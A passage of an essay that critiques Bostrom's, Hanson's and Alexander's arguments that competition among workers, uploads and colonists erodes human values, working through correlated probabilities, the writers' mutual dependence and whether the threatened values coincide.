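Suppose there are four such routes, and each has a 20 per cent chance of eroding some value. If the chances are independent, the value has a 59 per cent chance of eroding by at least one route. But if all four depend on a single doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is 20 per cent.

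The truth is probably in between, because the routes all require that competition continues, that no world government or agreement stops it, and that successors inherit the relevant values. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that coordination blocks every route, and that each route has a 40 per cent chance of working if it doesn't. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 44 per cent, and adding more routes could not raise it above 50.

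The writers aren't independent of one another either. Bostrom cites Hanson's papers on uploads and space colonisation, and thanks him for comments. Alexander relies on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and endorses Hanson's view that we live in a "dream time". Their agreement therefore provides less support than agreement among three writers who had never read each other. Separate evidence about fertility, investment and copying would provide more support.

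The routes must also threaten the same value. Leisure is a plausible candidate, since taking time off can make a worker lose wages, make a clan of uploads lose contracts and slow a colonist down. Devotion to a large family is a poor candidate because it increases the number of descendants, uses up savings and makes little difference to an upload. Listing all these competitions as threats to "human values" combines cases where competition erodes different values.

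When several competitions affect the same people, their effects can also cancel out. If religious devotion lowers devout people's share of wealth by 1 per cent a year and raises their share of births by 1 per cent, we can't count both as losses. Which effect matters more depends on whether wealth or the number of births has more influence over what the next generation believes.
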